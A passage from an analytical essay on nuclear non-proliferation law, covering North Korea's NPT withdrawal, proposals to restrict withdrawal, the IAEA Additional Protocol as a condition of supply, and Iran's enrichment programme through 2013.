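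The IAEA suspended most of its technical assistance to North Korea, and North Korea left the agency but stayed in the NPT. The United States proposed sanctions and prepared to attack the reactor and the reprocessing plant. North Korea repeated that sanctions would mean war. Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with an offer to negotiate.

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea would freeze its reactors and its reprocessing plant, under IAEA monitoring, and eventually dismantle them. In return, an American-led consortium would build two 1,000-megawatt light-water reactors, which would be less convenient for making weapons plutonium and would depend on imported fuel. These would cost about $4 billion, and South Korea would pay more than half. The United States would arrange heavy oil deliveries until the new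 reactors were ready.

North Korea did not have to account for its past plutonium until a significant part of the reactor project was complete. Fischer reports that the IAEA expected to wait at least five to seven years to see the two waste sites. American critics said North Korea was being paid to stop doing something it should never have done.

The critics were right about the false declaration, but reprocessing did not breach the NPT. Fischer notes that Washington could tolerate not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated. It could not accept further separation, even if North Korea declared the plutonium and put it under safeguards. The United States therefore had to offer something in return for a restriction that the NPT did not contain. In this case, the permission in Article IV probably strengthened North Korea's position, though the threat of war strengthened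 it much more.

The freeze lasted eight years. It stopped work on the two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, and kept about 8,000 used fuel rods in storage, where inspectors monitored them. But the IAEA held seventeen rounds of technical talks without settling the main questions about North Korea's original declaration.

### Enrichment, withdrawal and the first test

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme to enrich uranium for weapons. North Korea later denied that they had said so. It did not answer the IAEA's requests for information, and the consortium stopped the oil deliveries from December.

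North Korea had certainly bought enrichment equipment. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's president, wrote in his 2006 memoir that A. Q. Khan, an engineer who ran a network selling nuclear technology, had supplied the country with nearly two dozen centrifuges. How far the enrichment programme had got by 2002 is much less clear. An American intelligence official told Congress in 2007 that there was only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant that it said contained 2,000 centrifuges.

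Once the oil stopped, North Korea ended the freeze. On 22 December 2002 it began cutting seals and disabling cameras, and five days later it ordered the inspectors to leave. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. According to PBS (2003), North Korea denied in the announcement that it intended to make nuclear weapons and said that its nuclear activities "at this stage" would serve only peaceful purposes, such as producing electricity.

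Later that year North Korea said it had reprocessed the stored fuel rods, which held roughly 25 kilograms of plutonium. It tested a plutonium bomb on 9 October 2006, and American intelligence put the yield at less than a kiloton. A dispute over uranium had ended the controls on the plutonium, which was far closer than the uranium to being usable in a bomb. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that in January 2026 North Korea had about 60 assembled warheads and perhaps enough material for at least 90.

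### Did North Korea use Article IV to get the bomb?

North Korea's nuclear assets came from several places, and it had obtained some of them long before it joined the treaty.

| Asset | Where it came from | When |
|---|---|---|
| Trained scientists and a research reactor | Soviet Union | From the 1950s, before joining |
| 5-megawatt reactor | Built at home, copying a published British design | 1979 to 1986, mostly before joining |
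| Natural uranium | Probably its own mines | Before and after joining |
| Reprocessing plant | Built at home | From about 1987, as a party |
| Centrifuge technology | Bought secretly through Khan's network | As a party |
| Soviet power reactors | Never delivered | Expected after joining |
| Light-water reactors | Never finished | Promised in 1994, as a party |

Paragraph 2 of Article IV, on assistance, gave North Korea very little that it could use in a bomb. North Korea joined the treaty to get power reactors but never received them. The Soviet help that mattered came before it joined, and it built the reactor that made its plutonium by copying a publicly available design. Khan's sales were smuggling, which Article IV does not protect under any interpretation.

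Baker Spring, a defence analyst at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, reached a similar conclusion. In *Assessing "Rights" Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Spring (2006) told Congress that Article IV was only "a minor contributing factor" and that the main cause was North Korea's decision to circumvent the treaty. He points out that North Korea got little foreign help after it expelled the inspectors, but this is weak support for his conclusion because it doesn't address what the country gained before then.

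The permission in paragraph 1 is harder to dismiss, because if the NPT had banned reprocessing in non-nuclear-weapon states, the plant at Yongbyon would have been a violation as soon as anybody identified it. Inspectors would not have needed to measure americium to prove it. But the joint declaration with South Korea did ban reprocessing, and North Korea kept the plant anyway. A ban in the NPT would also not have made China more willing to punish a violation.

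North Korea also benefited from looking like an ordinary member while it built the plant without inspection. That advantage came from its delay in accepting the safeguards that Article III required, not from any right in Article IV. But membership also worked against North Korea, because it gave the IAEA grounds to demand a declaration and then show that it was false, which led to the freeze. If North Korea had never joined, it could have built the same reactor and reprocessing plant, and it might well have had more plutonium sooner.

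### How a state leaves

A party that wants to withdraw under Article X must give every other party and the Security Council three months' notice and state which "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests". Nobody has to approve the decision, and the article contains no penalty.

An NPT safeguards agreement remains in force only while the state is a party to the treaty, so a valid withdrawal also ends the IAEA's right to inspect under that agreement. The state can then use plutonium it separated lawfully as a member to build a bomb without violating the treaty or the safeguards agreement. North Korea also had a 1977 agreement of an older type, which covers particular facilities and does not depend on NPT membership. That agreement covered a research reactor, but not the reactor that made the plutonium.

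American and Soviet negotiators took most of the withdrawal clause's wording from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They added requirements that a country leaving the treaty notify the Security Council and state its reasons. Brazil objected that these additions restricted the right to leave. The Soviet delegate agreed that they were new limits, and justified them by the council's responsibility for international peace.

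George Bunn, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States, and John Rhinelander conclude from this history that the right to withdraw is not absolute, and that the UN Security Council may delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it. The council does have this power, but it comes from the UN Charter, and the council could use it against a threat to peace even if Article X did not mention the council. Article X adds a requirement of three months' notice. If the permanent members disagree, the withdrawal takes effect when the notice period ends.

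### Was North Korea's withdrawal valid?

North Korea gave one day's notice in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It had suspended its 1993 notice with only one day of the required three months left, and it claimed that it only had to serve the remaining day (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005).

There are good objections to this. Article X has no procedure for pausing the notice period and resuming it ten years later, and the point of the notice is to give other governments time to respond. The 1993 notice also relied on a military exercise by American and South Korean forces and on the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, both of which were old events by 2003. North Korea did complain of a new American threat in 2003, but it still maintained that it did not have to give a new notice.

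The objection about notice may have delayed the withdrawal by only three months. If the announcement of January 2003 counted as a new notice, the period ended in April. A more lasting objection is that a state should not be able to escape its obligations while it is breaking them. This principle is reasonable, but Article X does not include it. SIPRI points out that legal rules, not one party's discretion, should govern how a treaty ends, but the legal rule in Article X leaves the main judgment to the departing state.

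Official bodies have avoided saying clearly whether North Korea's withdrawal was legally valid. The IAEA reports that neither the treaty's parties, nor the three governments that keep its official text, nor the Security Council issued an agreed statement on the withdrawal. It adds that it is not a party to the NPT and cannot decide the matter. The Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*, written during the 2026 Review Conference, says that other parties do not recognise the withdrawal as legally valid. Many governments take that position, but the parties have not adopted it collectively.

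In resolution 1874, adopted in 2009 after North Korea's second nuclear test, the UN Security Council demanded that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" from the treaty and "return" to it. The first phrase suggests that North Korea had only announced its withdrawal, and the second that it had left.

The parties have had practical reasons to leave North Korea's status open at review conferences. If they declare that it is still a member, they must decide what to do about a member with a nuclear arsenal. If they accept that it left, they confirm that a state can break its obligations, keep the plutonium and withdraw. Either declaration could also complicate talks meant to bring it back. At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair held North Korea's nameplate himself so that delegates would not have to debate whether to display it.

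In the final document of their 2010 conference, the parties agreed that North Korea cannot have the status of a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty "in any case" (United Nations, 2010). Even this kind of criticism has since become harder to agree on. In 2026 the conference president dropped a paragraph on North Korea's programme from the last draft, apparently because Russia objected, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026).

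### Proposals to make leaving harder

While the IAEA strengthened its inspections after the failures in Iraq and North Korea, governments looked for ways to make withdrawal less attractive. France, for example, argued in 2004 that a state should remain responsible after withdrawal for breaches it committed as a party. This largely restates existing law, since leaving a treaty does not erase earlier violations. It would also have changed little for North Korea, which withdrew even though the IAEA had already found it in breach in 1993.

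France also suggested that the Security Council could bar a departing state from using nuclear materials, plants or technology it had acquired from others while a party to the treaty, and that the state should return them. This would work against a country with imported plants, although no government can return what its engineers have learned. Bunn and Rhinelander are unsure what North Korea would have had to give up, because its Soviet help was older, its reactor design was public and it had its own uranium.

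A group of experts convened by Stanford and Princeton universities proposed a broader rule, under which everything nuclear that a state has when it leaves the treaty would stay under IAEA safeguards. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing “Vienna issues”* (2024), a working paper by Australia, Canada, New Zealand and several European states, would similarly limit whatever a state "acquired and developed" for peaceful purposes as a party to peaceful use. Both rules would cover plants that a state built itself, so they would have covered North Korea's reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. But North Korea had expelled the inspectors before it announced its withdrawal, so it would still have had to be forced to readmit them.

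Germany proposed that a state in breach of the NPT should not be able to leave it. Mohamed ElBaradei, who succeeded Blix at the IAEA, wanted the Security Council to automatically review any notice of withdrawal. A panel of former ministers and presidents called for immediate verification of the departing state's compliance.

The Security Council took up parts of these ideas in resolution 1887, adopted unanimously at a meeting of national leaders in September 2009. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Arms Resolution Passed at UN Summit*, the council promised to address any withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a departing state stays responsible for earlier violations. It also urged, but did not require, suppliers to write contracts that let them demand material back and keep safeguards on their exports. The promise to discuss a withdrawal quickly does not commit any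 permanent member to vote for action.

The parties were even more cautious in 2010. Their final document records "divergent views" on how the right to withdraw relates to other international law. On the return of equipment, it notes only that "numerous States" acknowledge that suppliers "can consider" clauses requiring it.

### Why the proposals do not bind everyone

Formally amending Article X is close to impossible. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's Board of Governors at the time. Even then, it binds only the states that ratify it, so the government most likely to leave could avoid the new terms by not ratifying them.

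Review conferences work by consensus, and many governments regard their final documents as political commitments. The Security Council could impose a general rule on withdrawal, just as it required all states in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. Bunn and Rhinelander recommended this, but the council has not done it, probably because its permanent members prefer to judge each withdrawal by their relations with the state concerned.

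Iran and other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object that withdrawal is a sovereign right and that adding conditions through conference documents or Security Council resolutions would in effect amend the treaty. They think the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the treaty's bargain, and they see little reason to accept stricter rules for leaving as well.

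This objection is strong against Germany's proposal, which would add a condition that Article X does not contain. It is fairly strong against permanent safeguards on home-built plants, because states agreed to safeguards only for as long as they were parties to the treaty. It is weak against continued responsibility for earlier breaches, which is already the law. It is weaker still against return clauses in supply contracts, since a buyer that dislikes the terms can refuse them. But a contract covers only what the supplier sold, and North Korea had made its plutonium in a reactor it built itself.

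## 1991–2026: the Additional Protocol and attempts to make it a condition of supply

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and had a clean inspection record when it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. IAEA inspectors visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year to check the highly enriched uranium fuel for its research reactors, and found all of it in place. In April 1991, after an American-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its weapons-usable nuclear material and let inspectors search almost anywhere. They soon uncovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it at Tuwaitha in buildings close to the ones the IAEA had been inspecting.

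### What inspectors had missed in Iraq

Iraq had mainly tried to enrich uranium with calutrons, large machines that separate isotopes with magnets. The United States had used them for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few foreign analysts expected anyone to build them again. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing a truck convoy carrying calutron parts. Iraq had also bought centrifuge technology abroad and was designing a weapon, but it had not yet enriched enough uranium for a bomb.

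In the autumn of 1990 Iraq had also begun a crash project to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared reactor fuel and make a single bomb. Inspectors checked that fuel in November 1990 and found nothing missing. The coalition's bombing stopped the project a few weeks later. Inspectors learned of it only in 1995, when Iraq admitted it after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan.

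Governments spent the next six years working to give inspectors wider access, which could help them find secret plants like the one that housed the calutrons. It could do much less about the reactor fuel, which Iraq held lawfully and could have seized between two inspections.

### From special inspections to a new agreement

The IAEA could already demand special inspections of undeclared places, as its Board of Governors confirmed in 1992, but North Korea refused one in 1993. A special inspection also amounts to an accusation, so the agency rarely wants to ask for one. It needed an arrangement under which governments would regard visits to undeclared places as routine.

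In 1993 the agency's staff began a review of safeguards, known as Programme 93+2 because they hoped to finish it in two years. They adopted some improvements under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples during normal inspections. Others needed new legal authority, so in May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that each state can sign as a supplement to its safeguards agreement. The protocol is meant to provide assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021). The NPT does not require any state to sign the protocol.

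### What the protocol adds

A workshop that makes centrifuge parts contains no uranium, so a state with only an ordinary safeguards agreement does not have to declare it. Under the Additional Protocol, a state must declare such workshops, uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, every building on a nuclear site, and the state's nuclear plans for the next ten years. It must also report trade in items on the suppliers' trigger list, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

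These declarations help because a hidden enrichment plant needs machines, uranium and trained people, all of which come from outside the plant. Inspectors can compare the state's account with exporters' records, satellite images and scientific publications. If a government does not report importing special steel for centrifuges, that omission is itself a breach, even if inspectors have not found the plant.

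The protocol also widens physical access. Inspectors can visit declared places on 24 hours' notice, even if no nuclear material is there. If they are already inspecting a site, they can ask to see any other building on it at two hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, which can measure the enrichment of uranium particles too small to see. If even one particle is enriched well above the declared level, the state has to explain it, and such particles are hard to clean out of a building.

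The Additional Protocol still limits where and when inspectors can search. They are not allowed to check every declaration as a matter of routine, and a state may cover equipment or restrict their movements to protect commercial secrets. At an undeclared location away from any nuclear site, they can ask to take samples. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them another way, perhaps at a place nearby. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists wide-area sampling, which looks for traces of nuclear work across a whole region, among the protocol's tools, but the Board must approve its use before inspectors can ask for it.

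With these powers, inspectors in the 1980s could have entered the undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha on two hours' notice. Iraq's calutron plant at Tarmiya would have been harder to inspect, because they would first have needed a reason to ask about it.

### The broader conclusion

When a state has only an ordinary agreement, the IAEA usually concludes each year that the state's *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If a protocol is also in force, the agency can eventually draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that *all* of the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. It must first find no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or work.

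Drawing the broader conclusion often takes the IAEA years. Morocco's protocol took effect in 2011, but the first year for which the agency drew the conclusion was 2024. For 2025 it did so for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that have a protocol, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). It could not draw the conclusion for Ukraine, because the war with Russia prevented inspectors from verifying some of the declared material. A protocol therefore gives inspectors the means to look for secret work but does not guarantee that they can rule it out.

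### Who has signed, and who has not

The IAEA (2025) counted 144 states with a protocol in force in June 2025, including India and the five nuclear-weapon states, which have their own versions. The Arms Control Association still gave the figure as 144 in September 2026, but the European Union had already congratulated Guinea and Somalia on bringing theirs into force that year, so the total should be 146.

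At the end of 2024, 47 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no protocol in force, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*. Most have no nuclear industry. The table lists the more important of these states and their status, taken from the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

| State | Protocol at the end of 2024 | Why it matters |
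|---|---|---|
| Brazil | None | Enriches uranium and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine |
| Argentina | None | Has power reactors and has enriched uranium on a small scale |
| Egypt | None | Russia is building four power reactors there |
| Saudi Arabia | None | Plans reactors and its own fuel production |
| Syria | None | Secretly built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007 |
| Iran | Signed in 2003 but never in force; applied only for limited periods | Has enriched uranium to 60 percent |
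| Belarus | Signed in 2005 but not in force | Has two Russian-built power reactors |

Counting states therefore overstates the Additional Protocol's coverage. Togo and Vanuatu each add as much to the total as Brazil would, even though only Brazil has an enrichment plant.

### What it cannot do about declared plants

Japan's Additional Protocol has been in force since December 1999, and the country still has 9.9 tonnes of separated plutonium on its territory. If its government decided to seize that plutonium for weapons, the protocol would not slow it down. Nor would the protocol slow a government that seized a declared enrichment plant for the same purpose, since it limits neither the stock of uranium nor the number of centrifuges.

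States that earn the broader conclusion may see fewer inspections at declared plants. The IAEA can check ordinary used fuel about once a year instead of every three months, because it is more confident that the state has no secret plant for reprocessing it. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it relies on the agency being right that no such plant exists.

The protocol does help with declared material in one important case, when a state plans to move it to a hidden plant. A government that diverts low enriched uranium must enrich it further for a bomb, and if it uses the declared plant, inspectors will probably notice quickly. The protocol makes a hidden plant riskier to build. It does not increase the warning time if the government uses the declared plant openly and hopes to finish before anyone can respond.

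### Bush's proposals and the suppliers' long negotiation

In a February 2004 speech, President Bush proposed that within a year only states that had signed the protocol be allowed to import equipment for civilian nuclear programmes. He also wanted the Nuclear Suppliers Group to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have full-scale, working plants. The United States had signed its own protocol in 1998 but did not bring it into force until January 2009.

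Any government could meet the demand for a protocol by signing one, but under the other proposal, a state without an enrichment plant in 2004 could do nothing to qualify for one, however open it was. Canada, which exports uranium and wanted to keep the option of enriching it, was among the governments that disliked this restriction. The main industrial powers agreed to hold off on new transfers for several years while the suppliers argued.

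By 2008 Washington had given up on banning sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that did not already have it, and accepted a list of criteria instead. One criterion was that the recipient have an Additional Protocol, which Brazil refused to sign. The Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus, and Brazil and Argentina are both members, so it could not adopt the criteria without their agreement.

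In June 2011 the group finally agreed that suppliers should authorise enrichment or reprocessing exports only to an NPT party that is meeting its safeguards obligations and has export controls of its own. The buyer must also have a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force or, "pending this", suitable safeguards agreements, "including a regional accounting and control arrangement for nuclear materials" (reprinted in Hiroshima Prefecture 2026). Suppliers should also avoid handing over the technology inside an enrichment plant, so that the buyer can run the plant but not copy it.

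The wording about a regional arrangement fits Brazil and Argentina. In 1991 they set up a joint agency, ABACC, through which inspectors from each country check the other's plants. This is a real safeguard because the two countries were once rivals, but ABACC is mainly concerned with declared material, so it doesn't replace the protocol. "Pending this" implies that a protocol is on its way, but the rule sets no deadline, and neither country had a protocol fifteen years after the rule was adopted.

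The 2011 rules are not legally binding, and they cover only enrichment and reprocessing. For reactors and fuel, each supplier decides whether to require the protocol. Australia made it a condition of uranium sales to non-nuclear-weapon states in 2005. According to Hiroshima Prefecture, Japan and the United States both include it in their nuclear cooperation agreements. The American practice has exceptions, such as the agreements with Brazil and Argentina made in the late 1990s, when the protocol was new.

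A provision in a 2020 US defence law in effect requires the protocol for new nuclear cooperation agreements. The president can waive this by giving Congress a reason, as the Trump administration did for Saudi Arabia. Russia has sold power reactors to Egypt and Belarus, although neither has a protocol in force.

### Can a right depend on proof?

Supporters of conditions cite the words "in conformity with Articles I and II". They argue that if the right depends on a state keeping its promise not to build a weapon, other governments need to know whether it is doing so. Iraq broke its promise while passing every inspection, so governments cannot rely on ordinary safeguards to find out. Supporters therefore think a state that wants nuclear trade should accept the protocol, which provides the best available evidence that the state is entitled to that trade.

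Two groups of governments, the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative and the Vienna Group of Ten, want the protocol to be a condition of new supply arrangements. The Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026) comes from twelve governments, including Chile, Mexico, Nigeria and the Philippines, so support is not limited to rich exporters.

Most of the Non-Aligned Movement takes the opposite position. *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper by the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties to the NPT for the treaty's review process, says that extra safeguards must not "undermine, condition or in any way negatively affect" the rights of states that have already renounced nuclear weapons. The group wants a clear distinction between legal obligations and voluntary measures, and no limits on nuclear transfers to a party that has a comprehensive safeguards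 agreement. It argues that Article III already specifies the proof a state must give and directs inspectors to avoid hampering the state's development.

Brazil also objects on grounds of fairness. Its 2008 defence strategy ruled out new restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. Brazil has secrets to protect too, in its centrifuges and submarine programme. The protocol lets a state hide commercially sensitive designs from inspectors, which addresses part of this concern, but probably not the part about the submarine.

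The non-aligned states have the better reading of paragraph 1 of Article IV. "In conformity" describes what a state does, and a state with no weapons programme conforms whether or not it can prove that it has none. Nobody seriously argues that Brazil's lack of an Additional Protocol makes its enrichment unlawful. If the treaty already implied the protocol, states would not have needed to negotiate it separately.

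Their objection to conditions on trade is weaker because, as Goodman points out, the treaty does not bar suppliers from setting terms for cooperation. If a supplier refuses to sell Brazil centrifuges without an Additional Protocol, Brazil remains as free to build its own as before.

The non-aligned paper also supports some conditions of supply. It would forbid nuclear transfers to states outside the NPT (in practice Israel, India and Pakistan) unless they accept comprehensive safeguards. The parties had agreed on a similar principle in 1995, and a group of states reaffirmed it in 2024, according to a United Nations meeting record. Article III requires safeguards only on the exported items and the material they produce, so this principle also went beyond the treaty. Non-nuclear-weapon parties found it easy to accept because they already had to have such safeguards, whereas the Additional Protocol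 would place a new burden on them. That is a fair political reason to resist, but states that rely on it give up the claim that suppliers may never require more than the treaty does.

The paper's least convincing claim is that Article III safeguards provide "credible assurances". Iraq had those safeguards while it ran a secret nuclear weapons programme. The IAEA draws a weaker conclusion about states that have only these safeguards than about states that also have an Additional Protocol, so a supplier has a real reason to want better evidence, apart from any wish to keep its technology to itself.

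Many states that have accepted the protocol still oppose making it compulsory. South Africa has had one since 2002, but at the 2025 preparatory meeting it joined Egypt and Brazil in saying that adoption should stay voluntary, Hiroshima Prefecture reports. Review conferences have not settled the question. Flatoff and Kimball report that the 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document.

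### Did the conditions change what states did?

The timing suggests that these attempts worked in a few cases. The United Arab Emirates signed a protocol in April 2009, as it was completing its nuclear agreement with the United States, and brought it into force in December 2010. Vietnam signed in 2007 but did not bring its protocol into force until September 2012, when it was planning to buy Japanese and Russian reactors and negotiating with Washington. Both governments wanted nuclear cooperation from suppliers that cared about the protocol. They may have intended to sign anyway, since a country starting a nuclear programme has good reasons to look trustworthy.

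India is a more doubtful success. It brought a protocol into force in 2014, after the United States had negotiated nuclear cooperation with it and the suppliers' group had exempted it from the usual requirement for comprehensive safeguards. But critics quoted by the Arms Control Association call India's version weak. The non-aligned states noticed that the suppliers had given a state with nuclear weapons most of what it wanted while asking less of it than they ask of Vietnam.

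Supplier conditions do not explain most signatures. More than thirty states first brought a protocol into force between July 2011 and the end of 2024, and hardly any of them were trying to buy an enrichment plant. The European Union's members at the time brought theirs into force together in April 2004, before any supplier rule existed. For a country with no nuclear industry, the protocol requires little beyond some paperwork, and the IAEA helps with that.

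The 2011 rules also gave governments little incentive to sign the protocol, because almost nobody was selling the technology the rules covered. The United States has never transferred enrichment or reprocessing technology to a non-nuclear-weapon state, according to the Arms Control Association. A government could sign the protocol, meet every other criterion and still be refused. The rules probably had more effect on sellers, who could refuse a customer they distrusted by citing a common standard instead of their own suspicions.

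Conditions have had almost no lasting effect on the states in the table. Brazil already had the technology that suppliers were withholding. Egypt found a supplier that did not require the protocol, and Saudi Arabia persuaded one to drop the requirement. Iran applied the protocol from 2016 as part of a wider deal and stopped in 2021, after the United States had left the deal and reimposed sanctions. A condition of supply works when a government needs the goods and cannot get them elsewhere, but a state with its own enrichment plant needs very little from suppliers.

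## 2002–2018: Iran's enrichment, from secret plants to the 2015 nuclear deal

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water complex at Arak. Iran had joined the NPT in 1970 and accepted ordinary safeguards in 1974. In February 2003 it told Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, that it was building two enrichment plants at Natanz, a pilot plant and a much larger commercial one.

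Building the two plants may not have broken any rule. Under its arrangements with the IAEA at the time, Iran did not have to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and neither plant had received any yet. Iran did break the rules in the earlier experiments it carried out to prepare for these plants.

### What Iran had not declared

Iran had tested centrifuges at a Tehran workshop with 1.9 kilograms of imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. It first denied the tests and blamed the missing gas on leaking valves, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003). It had also used lasers to enrich uranium metal it had never reported. Between 1988 and 1992 it had irradiated about 7 kilograms of uranium oxide in a research reactor and separated a little plutonium from 3 kilograms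 of it. In 1998 it told inspectors that this uranium had been lost in processing.

Iran made some of the admissions only after inspectors had found evidence. For example, it acknowledged one set of uranium experiments after waste samples contained a compound it had claimed never to have made. By October 2003 it had conceded that its centrifuge programme was 18 years old. The hidden work included both enrichment and reprocessing, though the amounts of material were small and the IAEA had no evidence at that point of a link to weapons.

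The head of Iran's atomic energy organisation wrote to the IAEA that Iran had kept its work secret because it feared more "illegal sanctions" to stop it exercising the inalienable right in Article IV. Iran had some reason to expect obstruction. A foreign company was supposed to build its uranium conversion plant, but the contract fell through in 1997 and Iran had to continue from the blueprints. This might justify hiding purchases from hostile governments, but not telling inspectors that gas had leaked when it had gone into centrifuges. The safeguards required by Article III make no exception for a government that expects sanctions.

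### From a voluntary pause to a binding order

The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran in October 2003, and Iran agreed to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol before ratifying it. According to Langenbach's brief for NTI, the Europeans wanted "objective guarantees" that Iran would not misuse its programme, and they urged it to give up enrichment eventually. In early 2005 Iran instead offered to start with about 3,000 centrifuges under inspection. The Europeans refused, and in August Iran restarted the plant that makes uranium hexafluoride.

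Both sides had described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding, so Iran broke no obligation by ending it. But on 24 September 2005 the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iran's earlier breaches constituted non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and that the lack of confidence in Iran's purposes raised questions for the UN Security Council. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) shows 22 votes in favour, with only Venezuela against. Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa were among the 12 that abstained.

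The finding was well founded, since Iran had admitted the undeclared experiments, but the Board had known about most of the breaches for nearly two years. Its resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), noted good progress in correcting them. The Board acted only after Iran resumed work that the NPT allowed, so Iran could easily call the finding a punishment for exercising a right.

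According to the Congressional Research Service, the Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. In July the council demanded that Iran suspend enrichment, and in December it imposed the first sanctions. The resolutions of 2006 to 2010 also required Iran to stop building its heavy-water reactor and to ratify the protocol. Kerr (2021) writes in *Iran's Nuclear Program* that Iran did not comply with most of the resolutions' provisions.

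By November 2011, Natanz had produced 4.9 tonnes of low enriched uranium hexafluoride under cameras and seals, and inspectors had found no diversion there. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2011), the IAEA concluded that the plant had operated as Iran declared, but that the enrichment violated mandatory Security Council resolutions.

### Fordow and the weapons file

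In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA that it was building another enrichment plant, Fordow, at a military site near Qom. A few days later the American, British and French leaders, whose intelligence services already knew about the plant, revealed it publicly. Iran said it had given notice early enough because it had gone back to the 180-day rule in 2007. The IAEA held that Iran had accepted a newer rule in 2003, which requires notice as soon as a government decides to build, and could not drop it unilaterally.

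Fordow's size was better evidence of its purpose than its secrecy was. Iran planned about 3,000 centrifuges there, and its basic model, the IR-1, does roughly 0.9 units of separative work a year. A year's fuel for Iran's power reactor at Bushehr takes about 100,000 units, so Fordow would have needed 37 years to produce it. The plant could have made the material for a bomb in less than nine months if it started with low enriched uranium from Natanz. Facts like these count as evidence of purpose under the Foster criteria of 1968.

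Iran first told the IAEA that Fordow would enrich uranium to 5 percent, then changed the figure to 20 percent in June 2011. It had been enriching to 20 percent at Natanz since February 2010 to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. The reactor needed that fuel, and talks on obtaining it abroad had failed. But enriching to 20 percent also brought the uranium much closer to weapons grade.

The 2011 report also set out the IAEA's information about Iran's weapons work, which came from several governments, the agency's own inquiries and Iran itself. The agency judged this information to be "overall, credible". According to the report, Iran had run a structured programme before the end of 2003 that included buying equipment through military bodies, obtaining weapons information from a smuggling network and testing components for its own weapon design. Some of the work might have continued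 after 2003.

The IAEA's final assessment was less alarming about how far Iran had got. In December 2015 Yukiya Amano, ElBaradei's successor, said that Iran's weapons-related work had been a coordinated effort until the end of 2003 but had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some skills. The agency had no credible sign of any such work after 2009. It found no undeclared fuel cycle beyond what Iran had since admitted (IAEA, 2015). Any nuclear material in the weapons programme would have been too little to show up in the agency's nuclear material accounts.

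The report also shows how much inspectors could no longer find out. They suspected that Iran had used a steel chamber in a building at Parchin, a military complex, for explosive tests relevant to a bomb. They asked for access in February 2012 but did not get it until September 2015. In the meantime, satellites photographed Iran refurbishing the building, demolishing five others and scraping the ground around them. When the inspectors entered the building, the chamber was gone. Iran said the building had stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples taken there did not support this.

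Chin and Lincy (2015), in *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work*, read the assessment as finding that Iran "developed several components of a nuclear weapon". That is a little stronger than the IAEA's own wording, which was that Iran's detonators had characteristics "relevant to" a bomb. The IAEA also acknowledged that such detonators have other uses. The difference matters because, under Foster's test, making components relevant only to a bomb would breach Article II. No international body ever ruled on whether Iran had done so. The Board closed the file that same month, as envisaged in the nuclear deal.

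### Writing around the right to enrich

For ten years Western governments demanded that Iran not enrich uranium at all. A complete ban would have been easy to verify and would have kept Iran from gaining experience with enrichment, but Iran would not agree to it. In August 2003 Iran was testing a cascade of ten centrifuges, and by 2013 it had installed about 19,000. In hindsight, the Europeans would have done better to accept Iran's 2005 proposal to operate 3,000 centrifuges, though they could not have known whether Iran would stop there.

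In Cairo in June 2009, Obama spoke of a right to "access peaceful nuclear power" but did not mention enrichment, which left his position on it open. Christopher Ford complained at the New Paradigms Forum that this sounded like support for Iran's position but wasn't. In secret talks in Oman in 2013, American officials indicated that they could accept some enrichment in Iran. That November, Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) signed an interim deal.

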